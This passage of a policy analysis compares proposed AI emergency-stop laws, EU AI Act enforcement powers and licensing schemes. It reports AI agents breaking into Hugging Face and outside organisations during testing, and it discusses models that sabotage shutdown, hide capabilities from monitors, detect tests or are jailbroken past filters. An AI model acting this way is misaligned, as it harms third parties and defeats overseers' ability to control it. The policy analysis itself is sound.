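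Keeping judges out at the start makes sense because a court that wrongly suspended an order could not undo the release of model weights, and no judge can master a biosecurity assessment over a weekend. That reasoning is persuasive for the first week or two but weakens after that. A restraining order that a federal judge grants without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days. The FRONTIER Act would give a cabinet secretary 45 days, more than three times as long. Developers recently released six frontier models in three months, so 45 days is long enough for about three rival launches, and a company under that pressure may accept terms it could have beaten in court. The bill includes the temporary power that the Center for American Progress wanted but postpones the access to courts that the Center wanted with it. Congress could meet the objection by letting a judge review the preliminary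 basis for an order after two weeks while the order stays in force.

### Closing off the other routes

Section 8 would also restrict the government. Federal officials, including the president, could use only section 8 to limit work on a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another statute authorised the action and expressly referred to section 8. A developer facing an unauthorised action could sue immediately, without the wait that applies to a provisional order.

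This clause addresses the complaint that an emergency law would give officials one more weapon, but officials could avoid it by citing a different reason. Lutnick's letter in June cited the risk that a foreign military-intelligence service would obtain Anthropic's models. A future Secretary could send the same letter, give the same reason, and argue that section 8 did not apply. The company would reply that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive, which is enough under the bill, but it would need evidence of what officials were thinking.

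The clause also has an odd effect on smaller dangers. A risk below 50 casualties or $1 billion is outside section 8, so the exclusivity rule does not protect the developer. Officials would have to follow the bill's procedure for a catastrophic threat but could still use export controls, which have much weaker safeguards, for a lesser one. Extending the rule to any action based on a model's dangerous capabilities would remove the temptation to understate a danger.

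Informal pressure would be even harder to control. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed. A request might count as an action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting deployment, but a company that agrees to one is unlikely to sue.

A developer that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A company that barely reached the bill's top tier would take in about $4.6 million in revenue a day and could not afford that penalty for long. One with $40 billion in annual revenue would take in about $110 million a day and might choose to pay the fine and carry on. Its executives would worry more about the criminal penalty for a wilful violation, which is up to ten years in prison.

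### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu wants to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm". Companies would have to keep the technical means to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down entirely.

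Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could order a company to use these controls only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. This means that a system has done one of four things: sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down; concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage by doing something its developer or operator did not intend; or escaped control, which the bill describes as pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

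Each of these must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so an evaluation result alone would never be enough for an order. If UK AISI found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or watched it disable its own off switch in a laboratory, the Secretary could not issue an order. The bill does ask the Secretary to consider requiring companies to have graduated controls, such as a way to slow a model down, for use when there is credible evidence that an incident may be coming. But it does not clearly let the Secretary order a company to use those controls before an incident.

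One advantage of waiting for an incident is that investigators can establish whether a model ignored a shutdown command more reliably than they can predict whether it will help to kill 50 people. Waiting would also make it harder for a politically motivated official to invent a danger. Three of the four triggers (sabotage, concealment and loss of control) require no injury, so the Secretary could sometimes act before anyone was hurt.

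Lieu's bill works badly for misuse because it deals mainly with models that act against their operators' wishes. If a terrorist used a model's advice to make a weapon, the model would have done what its user wanted. A lawyer could argue for months about whether its conduct was "unintended" under the bill, and by then at least ten people would be dead. The FRONTIER Act covers both models that act against their operators' wishes and models that follow a malicious user's instructions.

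The two bills also make opposite choices about time and courts. Under one, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a request not answered by then would count as refused. The company could also go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a final version. Under an order like June's, Anthropic could have filed a case on the first Monday. But the order would have no expiry date, so it could last indefinitely unless the Secretary or a court ended it, and no one would have to renew the finding. A legislator could reasonably combine this bill's early access to a judge with the other's time limit.

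The fines are higher, up to $20 million for each day a company disobeys an order, but the bill has no criminal penalty.

The bill's coverage is less certain. It applies to systems whose computing cost more than $100 million and to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year. If that phrase means the individual model, new models and those used only internally would be exempt because they had earned nothing the year before. If it means the company's advanced systems as a group, the main developers are covered. The Secretary could settle this by rule, since the bill lets officials update both definitions every year, but a company under an order would raise the ambiguity.

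### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, is a useful test of both bills. The incident involved OpenAI and raised the question of how well developers contain their models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the hack led Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, to seek new wording on containment. The original text needed this change because it would require developers to protect their model weights and plan for incidents, but would not specifically require them to keep a model from getting out of a test environment.

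If OpenAI lost control of a model, the FRONTIER Act would require the company to report the incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, which makes the duty broader than California's. The duty would also apply during testing, except where a model deceived its developer in an evaluation designed to provoke deception.

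An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Secretary would have had to consider what the model might do next rather than the damage already done. The bill lists a cyberattack without human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe. An intruder who tampered with popular files on Hugging Face could reach many companies at once, so losses above $1 billion are conceivable. But if the cause was a badly isolated test system, OpenAI could have disconnected it within hours and ended the risk from that system. Since the Secretary must normally offer a chance to fix the problem first, the most likely result is a notice, a quick repair and no order. If the repair did not satisfy the Secretary, a narrow order could have forbidden internal cyber testing until an outside assessor had checked the isolation, while customers continued to use OpenAI's products.

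Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the first dispute would be whether the incident happened outside structured testing. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the government could argue that the environment stopped being controlled once the model reached another company's computers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so if the model was carrying out a test when it broke in, OpenAI would have a fair argument that the exemption still applied.

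The second dispute would be about whether the model's goal was unintended. If testers had told a model to attack a target and it went through Hugging Face to do so, it was pursuing the goal they gave it by means they had not approved. The bill's general definition of a loss of control covers unintended goals, though one of its examples, a system that alters its safety restrictions without permission, might fit better. Lieu's bill, written for runaway systems, could therefore fail to cover a model that broke into a real company to finish its assigned task. Congress could fix this by ending the testing exemption once a model affects a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

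### Britain, California and the next Congress

An amendment proposed in the UK Parliament would instead create a power to shut down data centres. An order to a data centre could stop training and internal use without the developer's cooperation. But it could also disrupt hospitals and banks that use the same building as an AI company. It would apply only to computers in Britain, so a developer that trained its models in Texas could ignore it.

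California may adopt an emergency shutdown power before Congress does. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that state recommendations released in November 2026 include one, but objects that neither the state nor the federal proposals define clearly enough what evidence would trigger such a power. The July text of the FRONTIER Act might not block California from adopting it. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the targets. An emergency stop order does not clearly fall into any of those three areas, and the exclusivity rule in section 8 binds only federal officials. A developer could therefore be subject to both a state and a federal stop power,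 each with a different test.

The sponsors now propose to leave more to the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated bill that would preserve state laws with stronger protections for people. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, so the details of section 8 could still change.

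The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It has six sponsors, three from each party, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September. By the middle of that month, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act is also still a bill, and GovInfo's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the version Lieu introduced in July.

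Neither has much time left, because bills that Congress has not passed expire when its two-year term ends in early January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority. On the day Trahan published her summary, three other members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, announced the outline of another bipartisan safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

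## The case for a permanent regulator that can withdraw models

Under both bills before the US Congress, a cabinet secretary would step in after someone raises an alarm, and the secretary's staff might be seeing the developer's records for the first time. Supporters of a permanent regulator want to give the decision to a body that has supervised the company for years, read the reports on its earlier models and already asked for fixes. Withdrawing a model would then be the last step in ordinary supervision and would rarely be necessary.

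The EU AI Act makes the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, a permanent regulator that can withdraw models. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### From an alert to a fine

*Article 90* of the EU AI Act lets a scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to back an alert, which means 31 votes. Members can start preparing one without a request from the AI Office. But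 an alert is only a warning, and the Commission decides whether to act on it.

Under Article 91, the Commission can set a deadline for a developer to hand over the documents it must keep about its model, and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of member-state representatives.

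For these evaluations, the procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, let it demand the model weights, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers try. CAISI and UK AISI, by contrast, get only the access that a developer agrees to give.

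Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The drafting is odd because the Commission can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", while the clause on withdrawal is subject only to the general condition that a measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article requires less evidence for taking a model off the market than for requesting a safeguard such as a better filter. A court would probably still expect the Commission to show that a milder measure would not have worked, because EU law requires proportionality.

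Before asking for any of this, the AI Office can talk to the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June 2026 had no such legal basis.

The measures are formally "requests", but *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, for refusing one. The same limit applies to withholding information or access, or otherwise breaching the Act. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.2 billion. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day would take four months to reach that sum. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101.

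### How fast the Commission could move

Very little in the Act forces the Commission to move slowly. The Commission can skip the preliminary talks, act without an alert, and set most of the deadlines itself. It must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, but a fine comes after the danger in any case.

Developers facing the withdrawal of a model have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), a website that hosts EU legal texts. A company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against its product. In an urgent case, the authority may act first and hear the company afterwards.

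The July rules also let the Commission impose interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears at first look to show one. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

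So the Commission could lawfully act within days if it can point to an infringement, but a dangerous capability is not one. Suppose a developer finds that its model can help someone make a pathogen, reports this, and installs filters that it has good reason to trust. The developer has arguably done what the Act requires. To act, the Commission would have to show that the risk assessment or the filters fell short, whereas the US Secretary of Commerce, under the FRONTIER Act, would have to show only the risk.

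A company might also challenge the interim power because it appears in the Commission's procedural rules, not in the Act. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described the draft rules as creating no new substantive obligations. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the rules only specify when it may do so early. That seems the better argument, but no court has considered it. The rules also set no expiry date for an interim order, so a developer kept off the market would have no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit.

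### What the AI Office has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not delay the enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text, which marks the Omnibus changes, shows no changes to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. PPC Land reports that enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025, but the current frontier models are newer than that.

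The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The most advanced developers got extra questions about systemic risk. The office had spent the previous year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission still describes as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

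The AI Office's first hard case concerns the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

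On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the hack, the Commission had still not gone beyond requesting information under Article 91.

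### Training and internal use

The two cases may also settle how early in a model's development the Act applies. Under recital 97, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), the Act's definition of a general-purpose model should not cover one used only for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this means the Act does not cover testing. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

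Both readings are defensible. A recital guides interpretation but does not bind as an article does. The exemption is also weaker for a model that customers can already use, because the developer owes the Act's duties for that model regardless of how else it uses the model. The recital also exempts purely internal processes, but only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose model writes much of the code behind its products might not qualify.

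Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It will often know they exist from the notices developers must send it. But Article 92 does not mention unreleased models, and nothing in Article 93 lets the Commission stop a training run. It can still warn a developer that the finished model will not go on sale in the EU unless certain safeguards are in place, and most companies would listen. A company that wanted the model only for its own researchers could ignore the warning.

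### One model report in the AI Office

Suppose a developer that has signed the code of practice starts selling a new model in the EU, and its Model Report reaches the AI Office the same day. The developer considers the remaining biological risk acceptable because of its filters, but an outside evaluator's report, attached to the Model Report, describes a jailbreak that got past those filters in an afternoon.

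The AI Office would probably call the developer first. It has the reports on the previous model, and the report on the new model must list what would undermine the developer's safety reasoning. If that list includes a failure of the filters, the developer would find it hard to object. It might agree to limit the model to vetted customers until it has repaired the filter, and the Commission could make that commitment binding without using an emergency power.

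If the developer disputes the jailbreak, the AI Office has to obtain access, find testers and reproduce the result. METR's ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 would be quick for a public body that must also consult its board. A confirmed jailbreak would give the Commission the serious and substantiated concern it needs to demand a repair. If the Commission thought two weeks was too long to wait, it could order the model off the market at once, relying on the evaluator's report as prima facie evidence that the developer had failed in its duty to reduce the risk.

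The model would stay on sale until one of these things happened. A developer can launch before the AI Office reads its report, so even a well-informed regulator acts after the launch. Only a requirement for prior approval would put the review first.

### Statutory powers for UK AISI

Britain's AI testing institute has more practical experience of testing than the AI Office but none of its legal powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, argued in 2024 that this arrangement could not work for long. Companies decide what the testers see and how much they learn about how a model was made, and the testers cannot act on a dangerous finding. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a legal right of access to models before release and a power to block those that appear unsafe. It also wanted the testing institute to work within a wider system of regulators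 instead of relying on laboratory tests alone, because a model's safety also depends on where people use it.

The public seems to agree in principle. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, 88% of respondents thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk of harm. But few people would say no to that question, which mentioned no trade-offs.

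The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law. Ministers still only ask developers to hold back unsafe systems, and have not proposed giving UK AISI the power to compel access, let alone to stop a release.

In September 2026, UK AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days at the White House's request. This is the best recent argument for a statute, though it also suggests the limits of one. A British law could make AISI's access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but many developers would still comply with an American request and launch in Britain a few weeks late. The EU can set the same condition with more leverage because its market is much larger.

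Giving the institute legal powers might also make developers less candid with it. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving the institute a right of access and leaving any stop order to someone else.

### South Korea's law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes binding duties on frontier developers. The strictest apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Because the duty covers the whole life cycle, it appears to apply earlier in development than the European one.

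The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company it suspects of a violation, and order it to stop or correct the violation. This structure resembles the European one and has the same weakness, since officials need a breach of the law and not just a frightening test result. Unlike the European penalty, the fine for defying an order is at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to collect fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer earns that much in seconds or minutes, so the fine would not make it obey, though it might do so to protect its reputation or avoid a harsher law.

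### Slowness and dependence on the companies

Critics of the European system say that it is too slow and that regulators depend on what companies choose to tell them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story reporting that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Even if that notice came promptly, the EU was still relying on the company for the information.

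In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories of an open letter argued more generally that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and evaluation results, and to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. Staffing makes this difficult. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forty people supervising every frontier developer may not have time to read the files they hold.

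Defenders can fairly reply that the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is a poor measure of how fast the Commission would act in an emergency. The Commission is asking about incidents that had already ended, so a careful inquiry does little harm, whereas a model still on sale with a broken safeguard would be a reason to use interim measures. They can add that the Commission no longer has to take a developer's word, because it can fine a company for false or incomplete answers, hear from its employees in confidence and test the model under conditions the Commission sets.

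The Commission has these powers in law, but it has not yet shown that it will use them. It has not publicly demanded access to a model or ordered interim measures, and its first urgent attempt at either will be against a large American company with good lawyers. It could prepare by evaluating a model that nobody is worried about, which would show how long access takes and whether 40 people are enough. More staff would not help with a model that a developer trains but never sells, because the Commission has no clear power over it.

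## The case for approval before training or release

Prior approval would require an official review before launch, whereas in Europe the review comes afterward. The developer would have to show an authority that the model was safe enough, and under the stricter proposals it would have to do so before training began. It would have to wait until the authority answered, whereas under OpenAI's plan a developer can release the model if the deadline passes without an answer.

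Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called for an approval system of this kind in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. He compared AI models to new drugs, whose makers must get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. He estimated that this costs drug makers around a billion dollars and thought AI companies should face at least a similar requirement, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

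### Why supporters want an earlier decision

Supporters mainly argue that some harms are permanent. Nobody can recall published model weights, or make an attacker forget how to grow a pathogen. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments usually act after a disaster. The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher doubt that people could recover from a system more intelligent than they are. They want approval rules that "prevent an emergency far in advance", so the rules would cover training as well as release.

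The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Dangerous abilities may emerge only after release, when users retrain the model or connect it to new tools. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. And thieves could steal a dangerous model that a company built but never meant to release.

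The risk of theft is the best reason to require approval before training, because an authority can inspect a data centre's security before there is anything to steal. The other two reasons are weaker. Abilities that emerge after release require continued supervision, and a model that can fool a company's testers might also fool a regulator's. Before training, there is no model to test, so any guarantee has to be based on a forecast.

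Supporters also think the burden of proof should fall on the developer because it knows the most about its model. A developer that needs permission has a reason to pay for better tests, while one that can release its model unless officials prove a danger benefits when there is little evidence.

Some politicians would go further than prior approval, which would let a developer go ahead if it proved its case. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

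### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938. The bill would create an evaluation program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requested, which could include code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would owe a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

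The bill is weaker than a clearance requirement, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the fine as a penalty for operating without "government clearance". It sets no safety standard and gives the Secretary no power to refuse a model. The department would test the model and report its risks to the developer, but a developer that had cooperated could release the model regardless of the results. The bill does not clearly require the testing to finish before the release.

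The bill could still lead to licensing. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licences. The program would also draw up options, including nationalisation, for use if superintelligence seemed likely. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the scheme de facto regulation that would certainly become active regulation, and notes that the bill provides no new money.

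The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence, published a largely favourable assessment of the bill, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Its main criticism of the domestic rules is that they would not require developers to disclose anything before training or internal use. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so the Secretary could arguably request files early. But the Secretary could not stop the run, and the ban on deployment applies only when the company gives outsiders access.

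By mid-2026 the bill had not advanced since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Like the two House bills, it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, proposes an authority that could refuse approval. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* calls for turning the US institute into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would run the agency, and fees from the companies could fund it.

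A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. It would submit a plan for managing the model's risks, including a way to shut the model down. Data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers were. At that speed, a data centre would take about three years to perform 10^25 operations. This low threshold for data centres would therefore make it hard for a developer to escape notice by splitting a run among smaller sites.

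A company that built a product on a licensed model would need an application licence. The agency would grant the licence automatically if the product closely resembled an approved product and added no significant capability.

Under ControlAI's proposal, no licence could permit an AI system to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, improve other AI systems, or reach outside networks in ways the regulator considered unsafe. A developer would also need a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the model would remain controllable. ControlAI does not say how good a risk plan must be to earn a training licence.

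If the agency refused a training licence, the developer could not lawfully start the run. An expert board could order the shutdown of a model already in use. In a version of the plan for other countries, ControlAI adds that developers who broke the prohibitions could lose their licences, have their systems deleted and face prosecution. Neither version describes an appeal.

The ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems might outlaw much of what developers already do with their models. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement. He is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition of the term.

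### Approval modelled on aircraft and drugs

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) gives a much more detailed design, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Before using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, a developer would apply to a new agency. The developer would describe the model, the training data, the safety measures and the security of the data centres, and predict the model's performance at set points during training, with margins of error. A board of officials and independent experts would decide whether the predictions were credible and whether the precautions were strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than predicted.

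The board could then hold the developer to its forecast. If a saved version of the model scored outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its estimates and might have to tighten security. The board could pause training without finding that a catastrophe was imminent, for example if the model matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly.

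During training, the agency would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan how to demonstrate each one. Salvador wants the requirements to be as specific as possible, like the aviation rule that emergency lighting must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The developer would run the experiments, and the agency would have full access to the model and repeat a sample of them.

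If the developer failed to show that the model met a requirement, the board could ask for more evidence. If the board decided that the model could not meet the requirement, the developer could change the model and repeat many of the tests, or propose a narrower release. Approval would cover only the listed uses, so any other use, including internal use, would be illegal. Inspectors could later suspend or revoke the certificate.

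The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) starts from the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices. The institute proposes that developers notify a regulator of large training runs, document their models and data, and submit to outside audits. They would need approval before putting a model on the market, and agencies for sectors such as health would separately approve its uses. The institute leaves the standard for approval to later work. It also concedes that the FDA judges devices in narrow settings, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

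### How licensing would change an emergency power

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could train and release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk and had adequate evidence for it. A licensing system would instead require the developer to justify approval with evidence before starting, and the authority could refuse simply because that evidence fell short.

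The authority would still need to act quickly if someone found a jailbreak in an approved model or stole its weights. It would then suspend the model's licence instead of issuing an emergency order. Officials would have to show that the model no longer met the licence's conditions, which is usually easier than showing that a catastrophe is near. If Fable 5 had held such a licence in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have named the condition that its filter no longer met, and Anthropic would have known what to repair. The unpublished US framework of 2026, which the Center for American Progress calls de facto licensing, gives the public no such conditions to check.

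Approval would also probably return some of the burden of proof to the government, because a company that had built a business on a licence could fairly expect officials to justify taking it away. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

### Delay, large firms and weak tests

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like a drug. The White House soon played this down, according to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing the idea. The essay gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after it reached Europe, and for high blood pressure only ten years after that. It cites estimates that delays to this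 and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials when an approved drug does harm, but rarely when a good one arrives late, so officials have a reason to be too cautious.

The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model is typically in use. This comparison overstates the likely delay, since most of a drug's development time is research and trials. Salvador puts the FDA's final review at 6 to 10 months, and would shorten an AI review by planning tests during training and checking results as they came in. But even a six-month review would last about half of a model's useful life. Salvador also expected each developer to produce a new generation of models only every year or two, whereas new models now appear every few weeks. Mark and Scher, who favour approval, concede that agency procedures may be too slow for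 AI.

Critics also expect approval to entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long waits. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts this risk and suggests lighter rules for smaller developers. Salvador considers the problem minor because only very rich companies can train a model above the threshold. That answers the objection for his own design but not for ControlAI's, which would also require licences for companies that build on other people's models. A fixed threshold will also miss a growing number of dangerous models as methods improve. Salvador notes that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion weights outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

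The weakness of the tests is a harder problem. An approval system needs a list of requirements that together make a release safe, and a reliable test for each. Salvador thinks both need significant further work before approval could succeed. Aviation regulators have learned from decades of crashes, but nobody has comparable experience with AI. Companies can also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it fitted 11 million cars with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests.

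Supporters can reply that weak tests are a reason to keep a possibly dangerous model off the market. That is reasonable if the authority is willing to refuse. If commercial pressure leads it to approve models on poor evidence, its certificate will make customers and ministers more confident than they should be. The essay in Out of Control also raises the objection that requiring approval would unconstitutionally restrain speech, though Mark and Scher expect a carefully written law to survive.

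A developer that could not get a training licence might also move abroad. It would still need approval to sell its model in the country it had left, but it could train the model and use it internally without permission. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit training and verify that its members comply. MIRI wants the planning under S. 2938 to cover such agreements. Without one, a strict national rule on training could push some of the riskiest work outside that government's jurisdiction.

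### A model with inconclusive tests

Suppose a developer wants to release a model next month. In an uplift trial on biological weapons, 6 of 20 novices completed the tasks with the model's help, compared with 4 of 20 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the groups are so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 37. Researchers would need nearly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points.

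Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would struggle to base a finding of imminent catastrophic risk on this trial, so the developer could probably release the model on schedule. S. 2938 would give the developer and the government a report but would not stop the release. Under Salvador's design, the developer would have to wait because it would not have shown that the model gives novices no substantial help, though the board might let it sell the model to vetted laboratories during a larger trial. Under ControlAI's plan, the developer could not deploy the model without a convincing safety case.

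If the model turned out to be harmless, users would have lost months of benefit while it awaited approval, though a limited release would reduce the loss. Under the emergency power, a model that did help novices substantially would have stayed on sale until someone found better evidence, perhaps after an attack. Approval is therefore most attractive when the possible harm is irreversible and a larger trial could settle the question within a few months. If no practical trial could settle it, the developer might wait indefinitely because nobody knows how to produce the required proof.

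## How other safety regulators stop dangerous activity

Most proposals for AI borrow from industries where officials can already stop dangerous work. American mine inspectors do so several times a week, while the federal government has used its emergency power over approved medicines only once. These powers differ in what officials have to show, who signs the order, and whether officials can stop one activity without closing the whole business.

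### Mines and workplaces

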